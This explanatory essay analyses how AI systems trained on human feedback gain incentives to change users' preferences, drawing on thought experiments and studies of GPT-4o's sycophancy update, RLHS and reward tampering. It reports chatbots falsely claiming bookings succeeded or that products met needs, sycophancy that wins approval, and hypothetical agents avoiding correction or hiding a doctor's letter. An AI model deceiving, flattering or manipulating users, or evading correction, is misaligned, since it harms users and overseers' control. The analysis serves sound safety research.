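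Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

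The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but none of their experiments involved real users. They also chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The results are weak evidence for the theorem about long horizons, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't make the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

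A few months later, a similar training signal contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but OpenAI used the word more broadly. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

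The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

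This account can't establish how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had combined several changes and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users come to dislike flattery, but not with someone like influenced Bob, who remains satisfied. A longer horizon also gives an AI more time to benefit from influencing users.

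Meta measured the effect of such a signal more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a Love reaction, a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to these predictions alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

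| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave Love reactions to only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase brought the rate to roughly 0.13%. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, and because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, it also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. Han and colleagues treat that as a flaw in the signal. They showed that training on momentary approval changes a chatbot's behaviour toward real people, but they didn't measure whether it changed what those people wanted.

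### When users approve of being misled

Ratings from real conversations suggest which kinds of influence momentary approval can reveal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that risked distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgments with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

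The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. Users in the latter two groups often expressed regret, and some who had sent messages written by the chatbot said things like "it wasn't me".

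Real-time scoring would likely produce this pattern. Users who regret an influence can penalize it, which is an advantage of consulting people as they now are, but users who have come to believe something false judge the conversation in light of that belief. However, the study can't show that the false beliefs caused the high ratings, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and Sharma and colleagues had no data on how the same users would have rated a more accurate chatbot.

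They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit risky replies, then had the reward model pick the best. Stronger selection didn't substantially change the share of risky replies. The broader training signal thus avoided the preference seen in users' raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

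Telling users to expect flattery may not make their ratings reliable. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulations of a user who revises their beliefs by the rules of probability.

Each simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, started with no idea how sycophantic it was, and learned more from each reply. On average, the users' estimates tracked the chatbot's true rate of sycophancy, yet some users still spiralled into false beliefs. When the chatbot flattered them too much, they quickly noticed and grew sceptical, so moderate flattery may be more dangerous.

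## Judging everything by the person at the start

A chatbot can earn a high rating by first changing the person who gives it. One way to remove that opportunity is to learn the person's evaluations before the system starts acting and to use them from then on. The initial-reward objective has the first self, θ₀, score every step:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

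Carroll and colleagues offer the intuition that an agent has no reason to change the person's later evaluations if they don't count. For natural Bob, the best policy at any horizon is to leave him alone, which is the answer most people want. Judging by the person's initial preferences also suits people who want someone to hold them to a decision. An assistant that kept scoring itself by Alice's original wishes would refuse her fast-food order.

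A common way of training AI systems resembles this objective. Developers collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and then keep that model fixed while they train the system to score well on it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model is fitted to one user's initial preferences. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot would learn to encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them himself. The resemblance is loose, because most reward models pool ratings from many people and don't represent any one person's initial preferences.

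### Keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his evaluations. This influenced Bob wants conspiracy content at every step, so the best policy by his evaluations always shows it to him, even though a single step of inaction would return him to his natural state.

This is called reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", which usually refers to advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society. Reward lock-in concerns one person and may last only as long as that person keeps using one system.

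The real-time objective also keeps influenced Bob as he is, but the initial-reward objective does so in more cases. If Bob recovers by chance, a real-time agent counts natural Bob's objection to the next exposure, so it converts him again only if more than two steps remain. An initial-reward agent converts him again even at the last step, because it still uses the scores of the Bob who wanted the content.

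Diana's case has the same structure. An AI trainer with this objective leaves her on the couch if it learned her preferences when she was tired, and keeps nudging her to exercise if it learned them after a workout. Many people would approve of the nudges, but the trainer's policy depends entirely on when it learned her preferences.

The intuition behind the objective is partly right about Bob. The agent gains nothing from Bob's state of mind, because his original scores depend only on what the system shows him. He stays a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of getting what he first asked for. The agent has an influence incentive but no instrumental control incentive.

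### Derek the poet

Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the person will keep those preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate being one.

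Ambitious Derek's scores favour poetry, so an initial-reward assistant pushes him into it and then encourages him to continue indefinitely. The poet he becomes assigns −10 to every step. After 1,000 steps his total is −10,000, but none of this affects the assistant's score. The assistant's best policy would be the same if he hated the life a hundred times as much, so the initial-reward objective can lead to results that are arbitrarily bad by the real-time measure. A real-time assistant would have left Derek alone.

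Carroll and colleagues give a clearer example, though they admit it is rather implausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. To get him to drink the two units he originally wanted, it has to make him want three. His original self would rate that outcome 0, up from −1, but his new self rates it −5 because he is missing his new target and worrying about it.

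Derek's ambition never depended on being happy, so one could argue that he accepted his fate in advance. This argument has some force for a person who foresees how they will change and chooses it anyway, as people do when they take on a hard vocation, but much less for someone who never expected to lose interest in the goal itself. Carroll and colleagues argue only that it seems wrong for a system to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal the person has given up, not that the later self's preferences should always take priority.

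### A robot that blocks the onions

In Bob's case, the agent has nothing to gain from controlling what he wants. That changes when the person's actions also affect the score. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment based on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. A robot and a human player share a kitchen. Each dish earns 25 points and needs three onions in a pot and one plate to serve it on.

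The player also enjoys some jobs more than others. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much they like carrying onions, and 1 − θ how much they like carrying plates. Their reward function is

R = points scored + θ for each onion they deliver + (1 − θ) for each plate they deliver

Doing a job makes the player like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

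Suppose the player starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates and points. They wander over to the far corner of the kitchen, find nothing that interests them and turn back. There are onions on the way, and dropping one in a pot would cost almost nothing and help the score. But it would also raise θ to ½, and the player would then prefer a different job. The reward formula gives these values for one complete dish:

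| Player's job | By the original self (θ = 0) | After one onion (θ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the plate | 25 + 1 = 26 | 25 + 0.5 = 25.5 |
| Delivering the three onions | 25 + 0 = 25 | 25 + 1.5 = 26.5 |

After one onion, the player would rather carry onions, and every dish from then on would be worth one point less by the player's original preferences. A robot with the initial-reward objective therefore has a reason to stop the player from picking up the onion or putting it in the pot. To protect 1 point in 26, it prevents the player from discovering a new liking that would have made the game more enjoyable.

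The player's later evaluations don't count toward the robot's score, but they affect it indirectly by determining what the player does next. The same is true of any assistant that works alongside the person it serves. So the initial-reward objective can give an assistant a reason to stop people from changing, even though it removes the reason to make them easier to please.

### Planning with the current reward function

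A natural fix is to update the standard as the person changes, so that the AI always judges by the person's current preferences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this idea for a related problem, in which a program computes an agent's reward and users can update the program. An agent that tries to maximize the rewards it will actually receive may tamper with the program so that it gives higher rewards.

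The remedy they examine is current-RF optimization, where RF stands for "reward function". At each step k, the agent scores its entire plan with the reward function it has at that step:

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; θₜ), summed over the later steps t

In the paper, θ describes the settings of the agent's program. For a personal assistant, θ would describe the person's current evaluations. When θ changes, the agent replans using the new function.

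Such an agent can undo its own work. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area, then receive an update and push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish agents by whether they take it into account when planning. Economists draw a similar distinction between people who foresee that they will change their minds and people who don't.

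The paper's example is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

Imagine that the agent, still rewarded for rocks, is considering a route past the user. A TI-considering agent predicts that the user will correct its program and that it will then collect diamonds. Its current function gives that outcome a low score, so it goes around the user. A causal diagram of the problem shows this as a chain:

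present action → next reward function → next action → later state of the world → score by the present function

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function would also choose all its later actions. It predicts that it will pass the user and keep collecting rocks, so it expects to lose nothing from the correction and has no reason to avoid the user. When the user corrects it, the agent adopts the new function and starts collecting diamonds. It is easy to correct because its forecast of its own behaviour was wrong.

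| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Standard, maximizing the rewards it will receive | Changes its settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| TI-considering | Leaves its settings alone but avoids the user |
| TI-ignoring | Leaves its settings alone and doesn't avoid the user |

A TI-ignoring agent, which ignores future changes to its reward function, won't protect that function against accidents, whereas a TI-considering agent would. The TI-ignoring agent also doesn't prepare for a new objective. While it values only rocks, it might push the diamonds into a corner from which it can't retrieve them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

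Designers may also make this choice without noticing. Q-learning, a standard training method, values an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available actions afterwards, and it may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents. A related method, SARSA, uses the actions that the agent actually takes afterwards, and some versions may produce TI-considering agents.

### What re-planning changes for people

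Carroll and colleagues applied re-planning to the initial-reward objective. At each step, the agent treats the person's present self as the initial self and plans H steps ahead using that self's scores. They note that this is essentially the TI-ignoring design, which they call "TI-unaware".

Re-planning helps Derek, but too late to prevent the harm. The assistant still pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious, because his scores at that point favour it. Once he hates being a poet, the assistant plans by his new scores and stops encouraging him, which spares him the endless −10s. But if giving up poetry revived his ambition, the assistant would push him into it again.

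Re-planning doesn't end the lock-in for Bob. Influenced Bob wants conspiracy content, so the agent shows it to him, and he is still influenced when the agent plans again. Re-planning would help only if he recovered by chance, because the agent would then use natural Bob's scores and leave him alone.

The kitchen robot would still block the onion. Everitt and colleagues showed that TI-ignoring agents have no reason to influence their reward function, but the result assumes that the function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A file on a computer can meet this condition, but a person's preferences usually can't, because people act on them. The robot ignores future changes in its own objective, but it still predicts what the player will do, and switching to onions would lose points by the player's current preferences.

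A TI-considering assistant would be worse, because it would also have a reason to keep its objective from changing. Suppose Alice's doctor writes to withdraw the diagnosis. If her assistant could predict that the letter would change her mind, and therefore its own objective, it would have a reason to hide the letter.

### Why periodic retraining may not free Bob

In practice, developers are more likely to fit a new reward model every so often than to update it at every step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this may not undo lock-in, because a locked-in person may ask for more of the same. If the developers ask influenced Bob what he wants, he will ask for conspiracy content, and the new reward model will match the old one.

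A chance of recovery helps little. Suppose each step is a day, and the content fails to keep Bob in his influenced state on one day in a hundred. A re-planning agent leaves him alone the first time this happens, which takes about 100 days on average. An initial-reward agent shows him the content again and almost always returns him to the influenced state by the next day, so he is his natural self only about 1% of the time. Monthly retraining would take about 100 attempts, or more than eight years, to fall on one of those days.

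Retraining works better when people change for reasons that the system can't block. If Alice hears from her doctor and changes her mind, the next round of feedback will reflect the change, but her assistant will keep acting on her old instruction until then.

### A population held to its past values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers published in July 2026, models how such delays could harm a whole society. Its standard simulation follows 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, for 10,000 steps. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, 40 for matters common to the whole society and 20 for local ones. Another such list, E, represents the values that best suit current social conditions. It drifts by 0.002 per step and can also jump suddenly.

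A person's values, V, move a little at each step. They move toward E as the person learns from experience, toward the average of the person's neighbours, and slightly at random. They also move toward M, the assistant's picture of the person's values, which is based on what it has observed so far:

change in V caused by the assistant = α(M − V)

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

The researchers call α "alignment strength", which they acknowledge is an unusual use of the term. It measures how strongly the assistant pulls people back toward the values it has on record. The assistant's learning rate, λ, determines how quickly it updates that record. Both α and λ are 0.1 by default, and the rate at which people learn from experience, w, is 0.05.

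For a single person and a steadily changing society, the researchers derived how far the person falls behind. In the long run, the person's values are (α + λ)/(λw) steps out of date. The default values of λ and w give these results:

| Alignment strength α | Steps by which the person is out of date | Steps by which the assistant's picture is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
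| 0.5 | 120 | 130 |

The assistant is always 10 steps behind the person, however far the person is behind society. People in the model use their assistant less when its picture of them is inaccurate, but with a steady drift of 0.002 per step, a 10-step gap is so small that they would still rely on it about 99.8% of the time. An assistant can therefore keep someone far behind society without giving them any reason to complain, which the researchers call a "trust trap".

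These assistants keep learning, so they are more flexible than an initial-reward agent. An assistant that never updated would have a λ of zero. With the other settings unchanged, the equations imply that people would move only one-third as fast as society and fall further behind indefinitely.

In one simulation of a sudden change, the researchers moved E by 1.5 units at step 30 and followed two populations until step 150. The population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly. The one with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes this second population as trapped, but it also contains a proof that the effects of any single shock eventually fade. With the default settings, the equations imply that people close half the gap in about 25 steps when α is 0.1 and in about 80 when it is 0.5.

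The problem gets worse if society's norms depend on what people value. Suppose outside forces such as new technology push norms forward, while institutions pull them toward the population's average values at a rate of 0.05. By the researchers' formula, norms would then change at half the speed of the outside forces if assistants had no influence, a third with an α of 0.1, and a seventh with an α of 0.5. They call this "double stagnation".

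None of these numbers comes from real people. The general result also follows almost directly from the set-up, because an assistant that pulls people toward their past values is bound to slow them down. The more informative finding is that the delay barely shows up in how people use their assistants, so developers who monitored usage would probably miss it.

The model also assumes that people's values should always move to E. The researchers acknowledge this limitation with the example of a society that is eroding its human rights protections, where assistants that anchored people to their earlier values might do some good. The same equations would then measure how well the assistants protected people from a harmful change.

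This assumption also complicates the researchers' proposed remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's pull when a person's values are far from E and restore it once they have caught up. In their simulations, this freed people from outdated values after a shock, and it worked better when the assistant also updated its picture faster. But a real assistant can't observe E, so it would need a substitute measure of which values suit the new conditions. Whoever chose that measure would be deciding which changes in people's values count as progress.

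## Judging everything by the person at the end

People often judge a course of events better once it is over. A student who hates a demanding class in its second week may be glad of it a year later, and a patient learns only afterwards whether a treatment worked. The final-reward objective relies on this hindsight. The self who exists after the last step, θ_H, scores every step:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), summed over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

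Carroll and colleagues support this objective with the intuition that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time. It also deals with stale preferences more thoroughly than the real-time objective. If Alice's doctor withdraws her diagnosis halfway through the year, the real-time objective counts her new view only from then on, whereas Alice at the end of the year would also mark down the assistant's earlier refusals to order fast food.

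The difficulty is that the agent helps determine who the final self will be. Carroll and colleagues consider this objective the most open to influence incentives of the eight they compare.

### One step is enough to convert Bob

Suppose the system has only one step. If it does nothing, Bob ends as natural Bob, who rates that step 10. If it shows him conspiracy content, he ends as influenced Bob, who rates the step 100. The best policy is therefore to show him the content, even with a horizon of one step.

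| | Bob at the end | Total over one step | Total over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| System never shows the content | Natural | 10 | 30 |
| System always shows the content | Influenced | 100 | 300 |

Mixed policies do worse. Two steps of inaction followed by one exposure would score −100, because influenced Bob also judges the two steps he spent without the content.

The real-time objective counts natural Bob's objection once, but final reward never counts it. Even if he assigned minus a million to the content, the best policy would be the same. That policy also doesn't depend on which Bob the system starts with. Likewise, an AI trainer that optimizes final reward nudges Diana at every horizon, whether she starts out tired or energized.

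The objective can also favour changing someone at the last moment. In the earlier example, both selves prefer inaction, but the influenced self scores every step 20 points higher. Constant inaction over three steps scores 15. If the agent acts only at the third step, the influenced self scores all three steps, and the total is 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. The agent gains 55 points by changing which self does the scoring.

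In the kitchen game, Carroll and colleagues expect a final-reward robot to block the plates until a player who likes only plates gives up and carries onions. Under the game's formula, carrying three onions raises the player's liking for onions from 0 to ⅞. Judged by these final tastes, the first onion is worth ⅞, although it was worth nothing to the player when they delivered it. The whole dish is worth about 27.6 by the same tastes, compared with 26 if the player had carried the plate and kept their original tastes.

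### When influence produces a harsher judge

Final reward works well when people come to resent what the agent did to them. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher score at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader gives lower scores. A real-time recommender that plans over several steps shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the disillusioned reader will never score anything. A final-reward recommender shows news at every step, because a reader who ended up disillusioned would score all of them.

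Charlie is safe for the same reason. Once anxious about dehydration, he would rate the result −5, so the assistant leaves him alone.

Derek is less fortunate, because the assistant pushes him into poetry, keeps him at it while he hates it, and relents only at the last step. In the model, his ambition revives once he gives up poetry, so the Derek who looks back is ambitious and values all the poetry. The scores of −10 he gave as an unhappy poet are ignored. A person can therefore be miserable for almost the whole period and still judge it favourably at the end.

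Re-planning makes this worse. If the assistant makes a new plan at every step and looks at least two steps ahead, it always schedules Derek's release for the end of its current plan. Each new plan postpones the release, so the assistant never releases him.

### Ratings that come after the effect

Ordinary chatbot training resembles final reward under certain assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to raters' choices between replies to the same prompt. The raters choose after reading the replies, so each reply has already affected them by the time they judge it.

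To draw the comparison, Carroll and colleagues treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. A reply is then a full sequence of steps, and the rater who has just finished reading it is the final self. The researchers also assume that the rater begins every reply in the same state, unaffected by earlier ones, and scores it from the state it leaves them in. The chatbot doesn't need to observe that state, because it can learn from the scores which replies do best on average, including those that succeed through flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out.

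Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this stretches the idea of preference change. If a step is a whole reply instead of a token, the same training looks more like myopic reward, which the next section covers. The raters are also often outsiders to the conversation, and then the direct incentive is to influence them rather than the chatbot's eventual users.

A closer match is a user's rating of an entire conversation when it ends. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved a chatbot in live use, reports that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. Training on predicted ratings therefore risked the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Users also tended to skip rating a clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictions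 favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers used the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies, and did not train the chatbot directly on them.

None of this shows that the conversations changed what users valued. Much of the evidence against RLHF is about truthfulness instead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made language models significantly more indifferent to whether their statements were true. Its tests included 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants.

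### Better knowledge or different values

A cognitive state includes both beliefs and values, so the person at the end can disagree with who they were at the start because they now know more about what happened or because they want something different.

Suppose a person learns the true outcome, o, and their values, v, stay the same. Their score is R(o; v), and the agent can raise it only by bringing about an outcome that is better by those values. If the agent can also change the values to v′, the score becomes R(o; v′), which can rise even when the outcome is no better, or is worse, by the original values. This gives the agent an incentive to convert Bob.

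An agent can also gain by giving the person false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer who models beliefs separately could remove this incentive by scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Correct beliefs wouldn't settle a disagreement about values, though. Tired Diana and energized Diana could accept all the same facts about exercise and still disagree about the nudges.

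Bob's case may involve both kinds of change. If he wants the content only because he now believes the theories, correcting his beliefs might bring back his objection, but it probably wouldn't if he has come to love the excitement.

### Rating after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a way to give raters knowledge of consequences during training. They argue that someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the prediction too optimistic. They compare two quantities, written here with v for the person's preferences:

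foresight value = expected U(outcome; v), according to what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U(outcome; v), according to a model of the world that the conversation has not affected

In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the person acts on a chatbot's advice, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading the model that runs it.

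The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping task, a customer chose among three products and needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could see which products had it. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training smaller chatbots.

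"True utility" depended on what the customer bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price at which the customer could have got that feature, divided by the price they paid.

With one training method, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products met their needs when they didn't. A version trained on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase was suitable averaged a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately, true utility was still 0.12.

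Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop using chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
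| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The purchases were hypothetical and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance, but the difference in hindsight ratings is large. Liang and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026 that covers the same three tasks and reaches the same conclusion.

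Training with hindsight failed in a subtler way when customers had only partial knowledge. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer was satisfied because the simulation revealed only whether the product they bought was suitable, and nothing about the others.

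### Hindsight after the values have changed

Liang and colleagues use the same v in both of their quantities, so their model lets a chatbot change what people believe but not what they prefer. Their experiment also holds preferences fixed, because the researchers told each participant which feature to look for. The results are good evidence that ratings are harder to exploit when raters know the consequences, but they don't bear on whether hindsight is reliable when an AI has changed what someone wants.

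The difference also affects how long to wait before asking. For fixed preferences, Liang and colleagues prove that N steps of hindsight give the difference in value between two policies to within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. A longer wait therefore brings the rating closer to the truth. If preferences can change, the guarantee no longer applies, and a longer wait also gives the agent more time to change the judge.

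Unlike waiting, simulation lets a designer choose who sees the future being judged. If the designer asks the simulated Bob for a rating after his conversion, he will approve, and the result is final reward again. But the designer could instead show the simulated future to natural Bob, who could then see where the content leads and object before it changes him.

This is still initial reward, only with better information, so it can hold people to values they would have good reason to give up. Someone who has never cared for opera may watch a simulation of their future self in tears at a performance and still not see the point. Designers can also give later approval a smaller role, either by treating it as one constraint among several or by requiring that the person approve of a nudge both before and after it. Later sections discuss both options.

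## Looking only one step ahead, and what the horizon changes

The real-time and final-reward objectives both let an agent profit from changing a person, because the changed person then does some or all of the scoring. The myopic objective tries to remove that profit by cutting the sum down to a single step. At each step t, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

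and disregards everything that comes after. Carroll and colleagues describe the hope behind this objective: an agent that takes no account of the future cannot plan to exploit a person it has changed.

The objective protects natural Bob, because the system leaves him alone however long he keeps using it. It doesn't help influenced Bob, who wants the conspiracy content now, so the system keeps him as he is. The objective also rules out good influence that is unpleasant at first. A myopic trainer never gets tired Diana off the couch, and a myopic tutor would skip any exercise that a student dislikes today but would be glad to have done next month.

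### Clickbait at a horizon of one

Myopia can also cause influence. If the news recommender described earlier looks only one step ahead, it always shows clickbait to a trusting reader, because it ignores the reader's later disillusionment. Once the reader is disillusioned, news scores higher, so the recommender switches to news. If that restores the reader's trust, the recommender goes back to clickbait.

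The disillusionment is a side effect, so the recommender has an influence incentive but no instrumental control incentive.

Looking two steps ahead is enough to solve this problem if the recommender makes a new plan at every step. It would save the clickbait for the last step of each plan, but it always replans before reaching that step, so it only ever shows news. The same endless postponement kept Derek writing poetry, but here it benefits the reader.

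Chatbots can also influence people within one step, for example through sycophancy. If a whole reply counts as a step, ordinary training on human ratings is close to myopic, because the chatbot is rewarded for that reply alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can still learn to infer what a user believes from the prompt and shape its answer to win approval.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

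Researchers had drawn conflicting lessons from cases like these. Some recommended short horizons to prevent influence, others gave examples of influence at a horizon of one step, and YouTube tried longer horizons to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these lessons by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes N steps to teach someone a difficult concept, or to wear down their resistance to an idea, an agent trained over fewer than N steps cannot be rewarded for completing the strategy. But more time does not guarantee more influence. In the experiment described earlier, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinions.

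A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to exceed the losses. The system can convert Bob in one step, but under the real-time objective, converting him produces a net gain only from the third step onwards.

A longer horizon stops the clickbait by bringing delayed harm into the agent's calculations. This works only if the harm eventually lowers the score. Influenced Bob never regrets his conversion, so it won't lower the system's score however long the horizon is.

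One system may be able to influence people in several ways, some slower than others. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that can use clickbait immediately and make people addicted over a longer period. Lengthening its horizon may stop the clickbait but make addicting people worthwhile for the recommender. They report that YouTube's longer horizon reduced clickbait, but it is still unclear whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

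### Influence that pays only between 6 and 15 steps

All three effects appear in one of Carroll and colleagues' numerical examples. An agent must commit at the start to either inaction or influence. Inaction earns 1 at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, after which the person has changed. The changed person rates the third step 9 and each later step one point lower than the one before.

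Over H steps, inaction earns H. For any horizon of at least two steps, influence earns

−20 + Σ (11 − t), summed over the steps t = 2 to t = H − 1

which simplifies to −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41.

| Horizon | Inaction | Influence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Inaction |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Inaction |

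Influence is better than inaction when −H²/2 + 21H/2 − 41 is greater than zero, which holds for horizons (H) of 6 to 15 steps. With only one step, the agent cannot change the person at all. With two to five steps it can, but it doesn't make up for the initial loss. The advantage of influence peaks at 14 points when the horizon is 10 or 11 steps. After that, each further step with the changed person yields less than inaction would, and at 16 steps inaction is better overall.

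The theorem that long horizons favour influence doesn't apply here, because it requires the changed person to yield a higher average reward in the long run, and the changed person's scores keep falling.

A designer who tested this agent at horizons of 5 and 16 steps would find no influence incentive at either, and could wrongly assume that the horizons in between were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Influence earns 1 per step, while inaction earns a small fraction of a point at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. They consider such flipping very unlikely in practice, and expect many kinds of influence to go from impossible, to possible but unprofitable, to profitable as the horizon grows.

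A designer who knows only the horizon length can therefore infer fairly firmly that training over fewer than N steps will not directly reward an agent for completing a strategy that needs N. The designer cannot infer whether shorter strategies exist, whether a slightly longer horizon would be safer or more dangerous, or whether the influence is harmful. Answering those questions requires knowing how long each kind of influence takes, what the agent gives up to exert it, and how the person's scores change afterwards.

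### Systems that are less myopic than they look

Even the inference about N steps depends on knowing the system's real horizon, which the training process can lengthen. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that pick the video they predict will lead to the longest whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Developers record the sessions that follow, retrain the predictor on them and deploy it again.

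Suppose a recommender can show a new viewer either a cookery video, which they will watch for 10 minutes and then leave, or the first episode of a conspiracy series, which they will watch for 5 minutes and then stay for one more item. After that episode, they would watch a cookery video for 2 minutes or a second episode for 20. At first, the recommender usually follows the episode with cookery. Sessions that begin with the series then last about 7 minutes, so the recommender shows new viewers the cookery video.

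The recommender occasionally tries other videos, however, and in these trials a second episode adds 20 minutes. After retraining, it starts recommending the second episode to anyone who has seen the first. Sessions that begin with the series now last 25 minutes, so after another retraining, it recommends the series to new viewers too. Repeated retraining has produced a two-step plan, even though each version picked only the next video.

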